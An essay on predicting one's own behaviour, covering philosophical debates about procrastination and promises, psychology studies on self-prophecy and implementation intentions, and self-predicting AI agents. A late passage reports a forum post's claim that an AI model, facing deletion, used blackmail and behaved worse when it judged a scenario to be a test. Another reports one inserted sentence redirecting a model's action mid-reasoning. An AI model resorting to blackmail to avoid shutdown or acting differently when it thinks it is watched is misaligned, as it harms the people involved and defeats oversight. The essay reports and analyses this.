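### Resolving against the evidence

Berislav Marušić thinks that predicting your own conduct can be evasive even if you don't deceive yourself. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he calls this epistemic evasion. You commit it when something is up to you and you settle whether you will do it by considering how likely you are to follow through, when you should be considering the reasons for and against doing it.

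Marušić therefore defends people who promise or resolve to do something difficult. A couple getting married may know how many marriages fail. In his view, they can still sincerely promise to stay together and believe that they will, because they base the belief on their reasons for staying together and not on the statistics.

Marušić and Schwenkler return to the example of a marathon with a lottery for places, and suppose that the runner has an 80% chance of running if she wins one. She can decide to run *if she gets a place*, but she can't sensibly decide to run *if she runs*. She can also make her plan depend on whether her ankle is sound, since an injury would be a reason not to run, but not on whether she still feels like running, because wanting to stay in bed is no reason to miss the race. She should still take the difficulty seriously, perhaps by joining a training group or watching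 *Chariots of Fire* the week before. They concede that she doesn't *know* she will run, just as someone who often makes mistakes in long calculations may not know that her answer is right, even when it is.

They complain that a decision theorist would have the runner conclude both that she will run and that there is a 20% chance she won't. This is odd to say, but it is a contradiction only if deciding to run means believing outright that you will, and the example of the man making ten carbon copies is a reason to doubt that.

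White's objection to Marušić starts with the example of calling your mother on Mother's Day. It would be nice to call, but your calls usually end with you saying something cruel. When you predict that this one will too, you admit that you can't settle now how you will speak later, because you suspect that you will abandon any resolution you make. You don't deny that you will choose your words or be responsible for them. White thinks you may well be right to send an email instead.

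Marušić also argues that if we let the odds of following through limit what we decide, we confuse how good our reasons are with how well they predict what we will do. White answers with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in, he will probably walk out without confessing. But confessing matters so much that he should go in anyway. He has considered the odds without using them to judge how much a confession matters.

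Schwenkler has defended much of Marušić's view elsewhere, but in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* he and Bierson add an objection about fairness. Suppose you are offered a well-paid job as a firefighter but are more cowardly than the next candidate. If you were advising the fire service, you would take a candidate's cowardice into account, and it would be strange to ignore it just because the candidate is you.

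Marušić does allow a gambler to stay away from casinos because he expects to give in there. The gambler has already decided not to gamble, and he uses the forecast to decide whether to visit a casino. Procrastinate seems able to defend declining in much the same way. Marušić's warning is more convincing once Procrastinate has accepted and has the book in front of him. The only question left then is whether to write the review, and looking up his past record would be a way of avoiding that question.

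### A friend who gives away a secret early

Someone tells Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly give this one away eventually. So he tells it now, when it will make him more popular.

Pierre's calculation looks like Procrastinate's, but most people would think much worse of him. White explains the difference by pointing out that Pierre profits from his own predicted failing. Keeping the secret would be best, telling it now and becoming popular would be second best, and telling it later for nothing would be worst. Popularity is a reason to tell now rather than later, but it is also a reason to tell now rather than never, and Pierre's duty to his friend already outweighs that reason. White holds that Pierre may not count popularity again just because he expects to fail in that duty.

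The Mother's Day email passes this test. Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason to prefer an email to a cruel call, but not to a kind call. Procrastinate also passes if he declines so that the editor won't be left without a review, but not if he declines because he dislikes getting emails from editors, since he would get those even if he wrote the review.

White's rule doesn't always forbid Pierre to tell the secret. If Pierre expects to blurt it out later, when it would do his friend far more harm, he may be justified in telling it now to someone who will do little damage with it. White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet because she will save $10 if she starts again. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, so his rule allows her to keep the packet, even though keeping it makes her more likely to fail. He considers a further rule against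 undermining your own efforts, but notes that she might already conclude from an ordinary calculation that she should throw the cigarettes away.

Schwenkler and Bierson agree that Pierre does wrong but reject White's explanation. They describe Leanne, whose friend tells her a harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will let it slip, and that telling it now would get a laugh worth $5 to her. Trying to keep it is worth

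(0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 20) = −$16,

while telling it now is worth 5 − 20 = −$15. She might as well tell it and enjoy the laugh. White's rule would stop her from counting the laugh, because it is also a reason to tell the secret rather than keep it all night. But nobody would think she had done anything wrong.

Schwenkler and Bierson's own explanation comes from Anscombe. "You can't move that, or the shelf will fall down" gives you a reason, which you can weigh against other reasons. "You can't castle, because you have already moved your king" gives you a rule of chess. You don't weigh that rule against the advantage of castling, because castling is no longer one of your moves. Anscombe calls considerations like this rule *logoi*. They think Pierre's duty to his friend is one of them, so gaining a little popularity was never a possible reason for him to tell. Leanne has no such duty, because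 she is only playing for money.

Procrastinate can therefore decline the review on the grounds that he expects not to write it. Once he accepts, he has an obligation to write it, and he can't drop it for a more interesting project merely because he is more likely to finish that project.

People can also give themselves rules. Suppose you resolved last year to stop smoking, and you are about to meet an old friend who smokes terrible cigarettes. Schwenkler and Bierson think it would be confused to bring a packet of good ones in case you give in. If you had only been weighing the pleasure of each cigarette against the harm, bringing good ones might make sense. But your resolution is a policy, and you would undermine it by planning for the evening as though you had never adopted it.

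These rules are not absolute. If you have promised to go to a friend's party and then learn that it is in a Las Vegas casino, you may be able to back out because your gambling could ruin your family. Allowing exceptions makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply. The theory explains why Leanne may do what Pierre may not, but we still have to judge which benefits are large enough to justify breaking a rule.

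### Not being able to count on yourself

Hieronymi thinks these cases have less to do with prediction than they seem to. In her happy cases, such as the adoption, a person predicts that she will do what she has good reason to do, and the prediction causes no trouble. Procrastinate has evidence that he won't write the review, but he has good reason to write it. If he drew a conclusion from each, he would have two incompatible pictures of his future.

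Hieronymi calls this a disunity in the agent. Normally, if you now think it best to write a review next month, you can plan on writing it. Procrastinate has to plan around next month's decision as though someone else were going to make it. She regards this as an ordinary kind of weakness of will and thinks the remedy is a good strategy. A parent who believes she should let her baby cry, but knows she will give in, can leave the baby with her partner and go out. If Procrastinate can't find a strategy, he should decline. Simply accepting with more determination would be irresponsible, because much of the harm would fall on the editor if he failed.

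Hieronymi also describes Pierre's mistake a little differently than White does. In her view, Pierre makes his second-best plan for the same kind of reason that would lead him to betray his friend later, and he already thinks it is a bad reason. She doesn't think he is in bad faith, since he never denies that the choice is his.

Sometimes you have no strategy and no second-best plan, and you are tempted just as you predicted. You still have to decide what to do. If you give in, Hieronymi says, you are weak-willed in the usual way, and the fact that you predicted it doesn't make it any more puzzling.

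### Tying yourself to the mast

The best-known strategy is precommitment, which means acting now to restrict your later options or change their consequences. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, but he knows that he will try to go to them when he does. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs.

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz used the story to introduce a paper on people whose plans change merely because time passes. Procrastinate may be one of them. Suppose that the 10 he would get from writing consists of 40 for the finished review minus 30 for the effort, and that he gives only half weight to anything that isn't happening today. When the invitation arrives, everything is in the future:

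writing: ½ × (40 − 30) = 5

not writing: ½ × (−10) = −5.

Accepting and writing looks like the best plan. But on the day he has to write, he feels the effort at full weight:

writing: −30 + (½ × 40) = −10

not writing: ½ × (−10) = −5.

He puts it off, although he has learned nothing new about the book or the work involved.

Strotz thought that someone who foresees this has two sensible responses. He can precommit, or he can choose the best plan among those he will carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. If Procrastinate can't precommit, he won't write the review even if he accepts, so he can either accept and not write, which is worth −10, or decline, which is worth 0. A consistent planner declines, as actualists say he should.

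Precommitment can make the better plan available again. Say Procrastinate agrees to pay a friend a sum worth 12 to him if he doesn't finish. The payment would come later, so he gives it half weight too. On the day, not writing is now worth −5 − 6 = −11, while writing is still worth −10, so he writes the review. Any penalty above 10 would be enough. He is still free not to write, unlike Ulysses, who can't leave the mast. He has used his forecast to change his reasons, but he still makes the decision on the day.

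All this depends on him making the forecast. *Getting Rational Now or Later*, a forum post, describes a distinction that the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin drew in 1999. A naive procrastinator expects to have more self-control in future than he has today, while a sophisticated one expects to keep having the same trouble. In their model, the sophisticated one procrastinates less.

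## People asked in experiments to predict their own behaviour

Procrastinate's pessimistic forecast was useful because he could do something about it. Most people are too optimistic when they forecast their own good deeds. Since 1980, psychologists have studied whether making such a forecast changes what people do.

The psychologist Steven Sherman ran the first experiments, with students at Indiana University. In the best known, some students predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and later received a real request to do it. Others received only the request. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reports that 48% of the students who made a prediction said they would agree, and 31% did agree when asked. Only 4% of the others agreed. The 91 students were split into two groups of about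 the same size, so about fourteen agreed in the first group and two in the second.

If the 4% shows what students would normally do, the 48% was a large overestimate, but making the prediction also made it more accurate. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". This one was only partly erased, because even if everyone who agreed had predicted it, about a third of those who predicted they would agree must later have refused.

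Predicting could also make people less willing to do what was asked of them. About two thirds of students agreed to write an essay against their own opinions when nobody had asked for a prediction, but only a third agreed after predicting what they would do. Sherman found a similar drop, from 68% to 42%, when the request was to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone.

### Predicting a vote

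Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned 60 students at Ohio State University on the evening before the 1984 US presidential election (*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, 1987). They checked that each student knew where and when to vote, then asked 32 of them, chosen by drawing slips, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. County records showed that 26 of them (81%) voted, compared with 16 of the 28 who were not asked (57%).

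This would be a surprisingly large effect for one question, but the study was small, and with a standard correction for small samples the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A month earlier, the same team had asked students whether they expected to register to vote. Those students' registration rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of students who made no prediction, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

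Larger trials have not found the effect. In Seattle in 1986, turnout was 86% among voters who made a prediction and 87% among those who didn't, though a question could hardly have raised turnout that was already so high. Gerber, Orlich and Smith, in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the Ohio study before a presidential primary in 2000. The Ohio callers had also asked students who predicted they would vote for their most important reason for voting, so the new trial separated the two questions. According to J-PAL's summary, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, turnout did not differ significantly among voters who made a prediction, gave a reason, did both or did neither.

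The largest trial covered 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania before the 2008 primary. In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) estimate that reminding people of the election and asking them to predict whether they would vote raised turnout by 2 points among those the callers reached. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 point to a gain of about 5. A small effect is therefore still possible, but not one close to the 24 points found in Ohio.

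### The effect across many studies

Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect, a name that also covers questions about intentions and attitudes. To combine studies that measure different things, they divide the difference between two groups' averages by how much individuals typically vary. On this scale, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 published tests and found that the questions had an average effect on later behaviour of 0.24 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who answered a question would be ahead of about 59% of those who didn't. Small studies with unimpressive results seemed to be missing, probably because nobody had published them. Adjusting for this reduced the effect to 0.15, which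 would put the average person who answered ahead of about 56%.

The effect also varied a good deal around the average. It was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them, and it shrank as more time passed between the question and the act. Questions that asked for a prediction had an effect of 0.29, while those that asked about intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant either, so they don't establish that predicting moves people more than intending does.

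Eric Spangenberg and colleagues, who reviewed 104 studies, were more enthusiastic. They concluded that asking people about a behaviour can change it consistently and significantly, according to *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (UCI News, 2016). Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), commenting on Wood and colleagues' review, thought the case for using such questions in public health was limited.

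The best reason for doubt comes from trials whose researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 health trials and found an average effect of 0.06. The average was 0.09 in the 37 trials without a registered plan and −0.02 in the six with one.

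However, these six trials are weaker evidence about prediction. In the largest, researchers sent nearly 20,000 people a questionnaire before inviting them to bowel cancer screening, and it asked about disgust and anticipated regret as well as intentions. Thinking about how disgusting a test is may not make people more eager to take it. Wood and colleagues also found almost no effect in studies that asked about regret.

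Asking people to predict what they will do probably changes their behaviour a little in some settings, especially soon afterwards. The early experiments almost certainly exaggerated the effect.

### Whether the prediction or a decision moved them

The experimenters could randomize who was asked a question but not who believed an answer. A student asked "Do you expect that you will vote?" might think about how often she has voted before. Or she might decide whether to vote, much as Liu and Price's guest could say whether she expected to order toast today only by deciding whether to have it. In that case, the caller has recorded a decision as a prediction.

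The callers in Ohio made this more likely by asking students for their most important reason for voting. That reason is usually something that makes voting worthwhile, rather than evidence that the student will vote.

Several proposed explanations also involve more than a prediction. Sherman suggested that people who predict an act imagine themselves doing it and connect it with reasons for doing it. Spangenberg and colleagues think the question makes people uncomfortable by reminding them of what they ought to do and of the times they failed to do it, and that voting is one way to relieve this discomfort.

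Jonathan Levav and Gavan Fitzsimons offer an explanation closer to the idea that predictions produce action. They suggest that when people find an act easy to picture, they take this as a sign that they are likely to do it, and then do it. Velleman might explain the last step by people's desire to understand their own conduct, while a supporter of active inference might say that no further desire is needed.

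Wood and colleagues tested this idea by rating how easy each study's question would have made it to picture the act. The effect was smaller in studies where they rated the act easier to picture, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. But the ratings were the reviewers' guesses about participants in other people's studies, and similar ratings didn't support the discomfort explanation either.

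Asking people to predict their behaviour had larger effects on desirable acts and no clear effect on risky ones. This could be because people decided on the merits, or because they tend to predict that they will behave well and then acted on those predictions.

A better experiment would give people a forecast of their behaviour without asking them anything. Researchers could tell randomly chosen students that a personality test shows they are likely to volunteer. If those students volunteered more often than the others, it would show that believing a forecast can change what people do. Even then, the forecast might have led some of them to consider whether volunteering was a good idea and decide that it was.

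### Intending to exercise and expecting to

Psychologists can ask people separately what they intend to do and what they expect to do. Paul Warshaw and Fred Davis proposed this in the 1980s, and *Discrepancies in Exercise Intention and Expectation* (Rhodes and Matheson, 2005) quotes their definitions. An intention is the degree to which someone has formed "conscious plans" to do something, while an expectation is their estimate of how likely they are to do it. A questionnaire might ask people how strongly they agree with the statement "I intend to exercise regularly over the next 2 weeks", then how likely they are to do so.

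People can give very different answers when asked what they plan to do and what they expect to do. A National Cancer Institute review of these measures gives the example of someone with repeated convictions for drink-driving, who may have no plan to drink and drive again but still expect that he will.

Warshaw and Davis's 1984 working paper, *Disentangling behavioral intention (BI) and behavioral expectation (BE)*, is subtitled "the latter predicts better". This makes sense because someone estimating what she will do can consider her past failures and the chance that she will change her mind. In *Expectations Are More Predictive of Behavior than Behavioral Intentions* (2015), Armitage, Norman and Alganem asked 152 students on a Thursday about drinking alcohol that Sunday. The amount they drank correlated at 0.41 with their expectations and 0.22 with their intentions. Squaring these correlations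 gives the share of the variation in drinking that each accounted for, which was about 17% for expectations and 5% for intentions.

Armitage and colleagues also followed 141 people at weight-loss clinics in Kuwait. Almost everyone strongly intended to lose weight, so their intentions did little to distinguish those who would succeed. Expectations at the start did not predict who would lose weight, but people whose expectations rose over the first four weeks tended to lose more weight over six months, even after allowing for what they had already lost.

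Other studies have found little or no difference. The National Cancer Institute describes the results of meta-analyses as mixed, partly because people are bad at judging how much peer pressure and changing circumstances will affect them. Many studies also mix questions about intention with questions about expectation. In one review, only 20 of 154 studies had measured intention alone. Using the word "intend" in a question may not prevent this, since people often answer by saying what they expect, as *What Do Intention Scales Measure?* (Davis and Warshaw, 1992) found.

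Among the 241 students in Rhodes and Matheson's study, intentions to exercise and expectations of exercising correlated very closely, at 0.93. But students who were less committed to exercising or felt less in control of it expected to exercise less than they intended to, and their expectations predicted what they did better than their intentions did.

Marušić and Schwenkler could say that the less committed students had only a partial intention, and that a partial intention is also a partial belief. The study gives them less support than it seems to, because one of its two questions about commitment was how likely students were to follow through. Students who rated that likelihood low were almost bound to report a low expectation too.

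Even if expectations always predicted better, they might not be what gets people to exercise. Your flatmate's prediction about whether you will take your umbrella can be more accurate than your own sincere resolution, but her prediction doesn't make you take it.

### Plans that say when to act

Intentions are still a fairly good guide to behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *Intention Behaviour Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between the two across 422 studies. But according to figures the National Cancer Institute cites, about half the people who intend to do something good for their health never do it.

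The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people add an if-then plan, which he called an implementation intention. Someone whose goal is to walk more might adopt the plan "If it is 7:30, I will walk." This is a small policy in the sense used earlier, with one entry:

π(7:30) = walk.

The goal alone doesn't specify 7:30 or any other time for walking, so she could sincerely hold it all day and still not have walked by midnight.

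Nickerson and Rogers write that such plans have affected dozens of behaviours, from exercising to collecting course reading from an office, and they cite Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis as evidence that plans help people reach their goals. Nickerson and Rogers's own trial in Pennsylvania compared planning with prediction more directly. Some voters only predicted whether they would vote, while others made that prediction and then told the caller when they would go to the polls, where they would set out from and what they would be doing just before.

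Among the people the callers reached, making a plan raised turnout by an estimated 4.1 percentage points compared with receiving no call, while predicting alone raised it by 2. Only the first effect was clearly different from zero. But the two effects differ by about 2 points, with a margin of error of more than 4 points either way, so the trial does not show that planning worked better than predicting for voters in general.

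The gap was much larger in households with only one eligible voter, where making a plan raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points and predicting raised it by 1.1. In larger households, neither had a significant effect. Nickerson and Rogers did not expect this difference and looked for an explanation afterwards, so it needs confirming in another trial.

They suggest that people who live with other voters have often talked about when to go and already have a plan. This fits the answers the callers got, since people in one-voter households were more likely to say they didn't know what time they would vote. The callers had left out the most regular primary voters, who could have answered with a forecast, such as "Probably after work, since that's when I usually go." Someone with no usual time would have had to choose one.

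## Artificial agents that act by predicting themselves

Asking voters to predict their own behavior had at most a small effect on what they did. Self-prediction has a much larger effect on what some artificial agents do. One such agent is Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues described in 2023 in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*.

Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, initially gives more credence to simpler ones, and updates on what it observes. To choose an action, it searches all the plans it could follow for the one with the highest expected reward, which no computer could do in full.

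Self-AIXI skips the search. Besides its beliefs about the environment, it has beliefs about which policy it is following, and it updates them whenever it acts, as a stranger watching it might. To evaluate an act, it supposes that it does the act now and afterwards behaves as it expects itself to behave. Its policy is

π(h) = the act a with the highest Q(h, a),

where h is everything that has happened so far and Q(h, a) is the reward it expects from doing a and then acting as predicted. So it forecasts its later acts, but it chooses the present one by comparing values.

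### What the comparison adds

Suppose Self-AIXI is invited to review a book, as Professor Procrastinate was, and like him predicts only a 20% chance that it would write the review. If it values the outcomes as he does, it declines.

But if the agent has already accepted, it is now choosing whether to write the review, so it leaves the 20% forecast out of its calculation. Writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth −10, so it writes the review. An agent that acted on the forecast instead would write one review in five, earn −6 on average, and build up a record that confirmed the forecast.

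Catt and colleagues point out that, by the agent's own estimates, the best act is always worth at least as much as the one it predicted. Learning from having taken the best act improves the agent's predictions of its later conduct and the values it calculates from them. Next time, it expects to write the review, so it has a reason to accept.

But the agent may never accept. As long as it predicts 20%, it declines, so it gets no direct evidence of what it would do with the book on its desk. It might infer this from how it behaves elsewhere, but that isn't guaranteed.

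### Repairs to the proof

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's over time, under three assumptions. The first is that the true environment is among those the agent considers. The second is that the agent's own policy is among those it thinks it might be following. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because the policy depends on the agent's beliefs about that policy. The third is that the agent's shortfall from the best policy is not much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this last condition holds except in exotic cases. They also tested scaled-down versions of both agents in five environments, where Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three and equally well in two.

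In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show how the agent's policy can be among those it considers. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the device. A program could try to do the opposite of whatever the device predicted, as Bob did with the researchers' machine. The device avoids contradicting itself by answering some questions at random, much as Bob could have tossed a coin to make a 50% prediction correct. But Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody had shown the condition about avoided acts to hold for any set of policies and environments.

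Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove that condition by having the agent occasionally act at random. Suppose the agent starts at 20%, as if it had written two reviews out of ten. Whenever it accepts an invitation at random, it writes the review. After seven such reviews, its record is 9 out of 17, or about 53%, and it starts accepting by choice. Kim and Lee prove that such an agent gets close to the best possible reward, provided that the true environment and its own policy are among those it considers. It can only get close because it never stops acting at random.

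Another agent has no model of its environment or of its own acts. It predicts only how much reward will follow each act, then takes the act with the highest prediction. This design omits nearly everything else in Self-AIXI, but it still compares acts by their predicted reward.

### An agent that includes itself in its picture of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its surroundings. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, so its own actions can be evidence about the rest of the universe.

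This matters most when other agents resemble it. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Say that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Let r be the agent's credence that the other player will do the same as it does. If it treats its act as evidence, the two acts are worth

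cooperating: 3r

defecting: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7 (about 71%), and r is 1 for an exact copy. A causal decision theorist would defect, since its choice doesn't affect the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory here. They also argue that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will give real weight from the start to the possibility that another agent is similar to it, because a universe in which two agents run the same program is simpler to describe than one in which they run unrelated programs.

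An agent can treat an act as evidence only if it gave that act a nonzero probability beforehand. Otherwise it would be dividing by zero, like the program choosing between $5 and $10. One way to ensure this is to give some credence to a universe in which everything happens at random.

This agent predicts its own actions but still chooses them by their value. In one version, it ignores the forecast of its own actions and searches for the best policy. In another, it looks one step ahead and relies on the forecast for its later actions, as Self-AIXI does.

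### Mistaking your own act for evidence

Treating an act as evidence can also go wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A predictive model is trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on the information the expert relies on. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize.

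Now the model has to play. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random, and it picks box 1. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the pick and o what is in the box. If the model treats the pick as the expert's, it conditions on it:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a),

where the sum runs over the two places the prize could be. The expert picks box 1 only when the prize is there, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) is 1, and the probability of finding the prize is

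(1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1.

The model would have been just as certain about box 2. If it treats the pick as its own, it should instead intervene on the act, which statisticians write as do(a). Its beliefs about where the prize is then stay as they were before it picked:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

(1 × ½) + (0 × ½) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. It can survive evidence against it. Suppose the expert is right only 95% of the time, and the model gets a glimpse into box 1 that is right 80% of the time. The glimpse suggests a frog. If the model treats its pick as the expert's, its credence that the prize is in box 1 is

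(0.95 × 0.2) / ((0.95 × 0.2) + (0.05 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.83.

That would be sensible if the expert had picked the box. For the model's own random pick, the right answer is 0.2.

Language models can make the same mistake with their own words. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses Maxwell. People who name an author usually know who wrote the paper, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it, and repeat the name with more confidence.

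An act can be good evidence even when the agent picked it at random. If someone puts the prize in whichever box the model picks, as Carlo's mother bought whatever present he expected, the model can be certain of finding it. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, both choices come from the same program, so each is a good guide to the other. By contrast, the imitator's random pick has no connection with where somebody put the prize. Ortega and colleagues stress that calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

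An agent like the one Meulemans and colleagues describe could learn this. Suppose it is 90% confident that its picks track the prize, as the expert's do, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that it is guessing. It then expects to find the prize with probability

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95.

If the model finds a frog, it can rule out being like the expert, and next time it will expect the prize with probability 0.5. But it can only do this if it has considered the possibility that it was guessing, and a model that has only ever watched the expert may not have considered that.

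Ortega and colleagues proposed correcting the model during training by showing it what the expert would have done. Douglas and colleagues point out that this requires an expert who can see the hidden information. They prove that retraining the model on its own actions also works. Half the boxes it picks contain a frog, so after retraining on those games, it no longer expects to find a prize just because it picked a box.

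### Expecting to play like someone else

Douglas and colleagues also found a mistake about the agent's future acts, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. The agent in their card game copied the predicted play of winners. Because of this mistake, it tended to avoid opening with a diamond, even though three diamonds always win.

The agent was choosing its first card as if one of the random players in the model's data would play the other two.

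Adding some good players to the data helps less than you might expect. Suppose 10% of the players always play three diamonds and the rest play at random. The winners who open with each card are then

diamond: 0.1 + (0.9 × 1/8) = 0.2125

heart: 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225

as shares of all players. An agent that copies the winners still opens with a diamond only about 49% of the time. A larger model wouldn't do any better, because these figures are correct for the players it learned from.

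Professor Procrastinate also avoids a good plan because he expects to spoil it later. His prediction about himself is correct, whereas the card player is allowing for mistakes that other people would make.

Douglas and colleagues produced both mistakes in small neural networks that predict which act would lead to a chosen reward. Retraining the networks on games they had played themselves reduced the mistakes. In a related result, Kim and Lee have since proved that their agent, which predicts only rewards, may choose the acts that work best for another player if it learns from that player's games. As a result, it may not learn to do as well as possible, even where AIXI would.

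Retraining also creates a loop, because a model's predictions determine its actions and its actions supply the data for its next predictions. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies agents that learn this way and defines a predictive equilibrium, where the loop can settle. For neural networks, there may be no model that best predicts the data it produces. But under standard assumptions there is at least a local equilibrium, where small changes to the model don't improve its predictions. The card player has a stronger guarantee, because retraining leads it to the best policy.

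### Interrupting a language model before it acts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. To test whether a model can predict its own actions, researchers could describe a situation, ask what it would do, and then put it in that situation in a separate conversation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a slightly different experiment, on how easily a model's leaning towards an action changes while it is still reasoning.

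The experimenters chose 240 points partway through a model's reasoning. They grouped points into six bands by how likely the model was, at that point, to take the action it eventually took, and chose 40 from each band. At each point they added a sentence and made the model act immediately. They repeated this with three different sentences, for a total of 720 forced actions. One sentence claimed that the model's second most likely action was correct, one was supportive, and one was neutral and named no action.

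The main analysis covers the 201 points where an added sentence recommended a different action from the one the model took without it. The sentence made the model more likely to take the recommended action, mostly because of what it claimed rather than because of the extra text. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning (correlation −0.44). When the experimenters controlled for position in the reasoning, the model's confidence in its eventual action made only a small further difference (correlation −0.18).

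One sentence can therefore redirect the model, much as a stranger's remark redirected Yudkowsky's agent. But this sentence claimed that another action was *correct*, whereas the stranger predicted what the agent would do. People also reconsider when they read that they are about to make a mistake. To test whether a prediction alone would redirect the model, the experimenters would have to add something like "I am going to choose B", without saying whether B is a good choice. The experiment also doesn't measure how well the model predicts itself, because the probabilities came from making it act, not from asking what it expected to do.

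### Whether a language model trained on rewards is still a predictor

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then have it write answers, score them, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. At both stages, the model outputs a probability for each possible next word.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post, argues that a language model remains a predictor and has no utility function. It writes by inferring what kind of world would best fit the text so far and continuing accordingly. The post's main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognises that a scenario is artificial but still acts unethically about 25% of the time when it thinks it is being evaluated. In one case, when it had access to blackmail material and was about to be deleted, it called the set-up a "clear AI safety sandbox"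 and blackmail a perfect fit for the scenario. The post argues that if Gemini had a stable preference about blackmail, its behaviour should not depend so much on what sort of test it thinks it is in.

This is suggestive, but a model could also have a stable preference for doing what its testers seem to want. Gemini behaves worse when it thinks the scenario is a puzzle or a simulation, where its testers might expect bad behaviour, and better when it suspects a trap.

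Meulemans and colleagues say that developers usually treat the predictive model only as a starting point for a policy, which they then improve by rewarding what has worked. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question get it wrong. A good predictor of text gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. Developers then reward right answers until that probability reaches 0.99. The model is now much worse at predicting what people write. Its predictions of its own answers are perfectly accurate, but they were just as accurate before, because the model writes each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. Like the agent that does whatever it predicts it will do, the model could not have improved its answers by trying to predict itself more accurately.

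Defenders of the predictor view have a good reply. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its original predictions, and Douglas and colleagues mention research that treats this kind of training as a form of inference. With the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward for an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Say that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The odds of a right answer start at 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.76. A Bayesian would make exactly this change on seeing evidence that favoured the right answer by 7.4 to 1. The model could then be predicting what someone would write *given that the answer scored well*, just as the card player predicts what a winner would do.

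But nobody has seen any such evidence. The factor of 7.4 comes from the reward and penalty the developers chose. If they had rewarded the wrong answer instead, the same formula would have lowered the right answer's probability to about 0.05.

*Math for AI safety* compares the two views and finds that both start with a model of the world, beliefs and a policy. One view adds a utility function, and the other a distribution over the observations the agent is aiming for. The forum post defines an agent's goals as things that the agent believes will probably happen and that depend on its actions, a definition that is meant to need neither addition. For example, "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone who expects to reach for a glass of water.

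This definition counts too many things as goals. Petra expects her flight to Paris to contribute to global warming, and that contribution depends on her taking the flight, but she isn't trying to cause it. By this definition, if Procrastinate accepts the review and expects to let the editor down, letting the editor down would be one of his goals.

The post acknowledges that its definition also leaves out goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. It suggests that an athlete's drive might be a strong bias towards believing "I will win a medal", much like the upward bias in the runner's belief that she would win her race.
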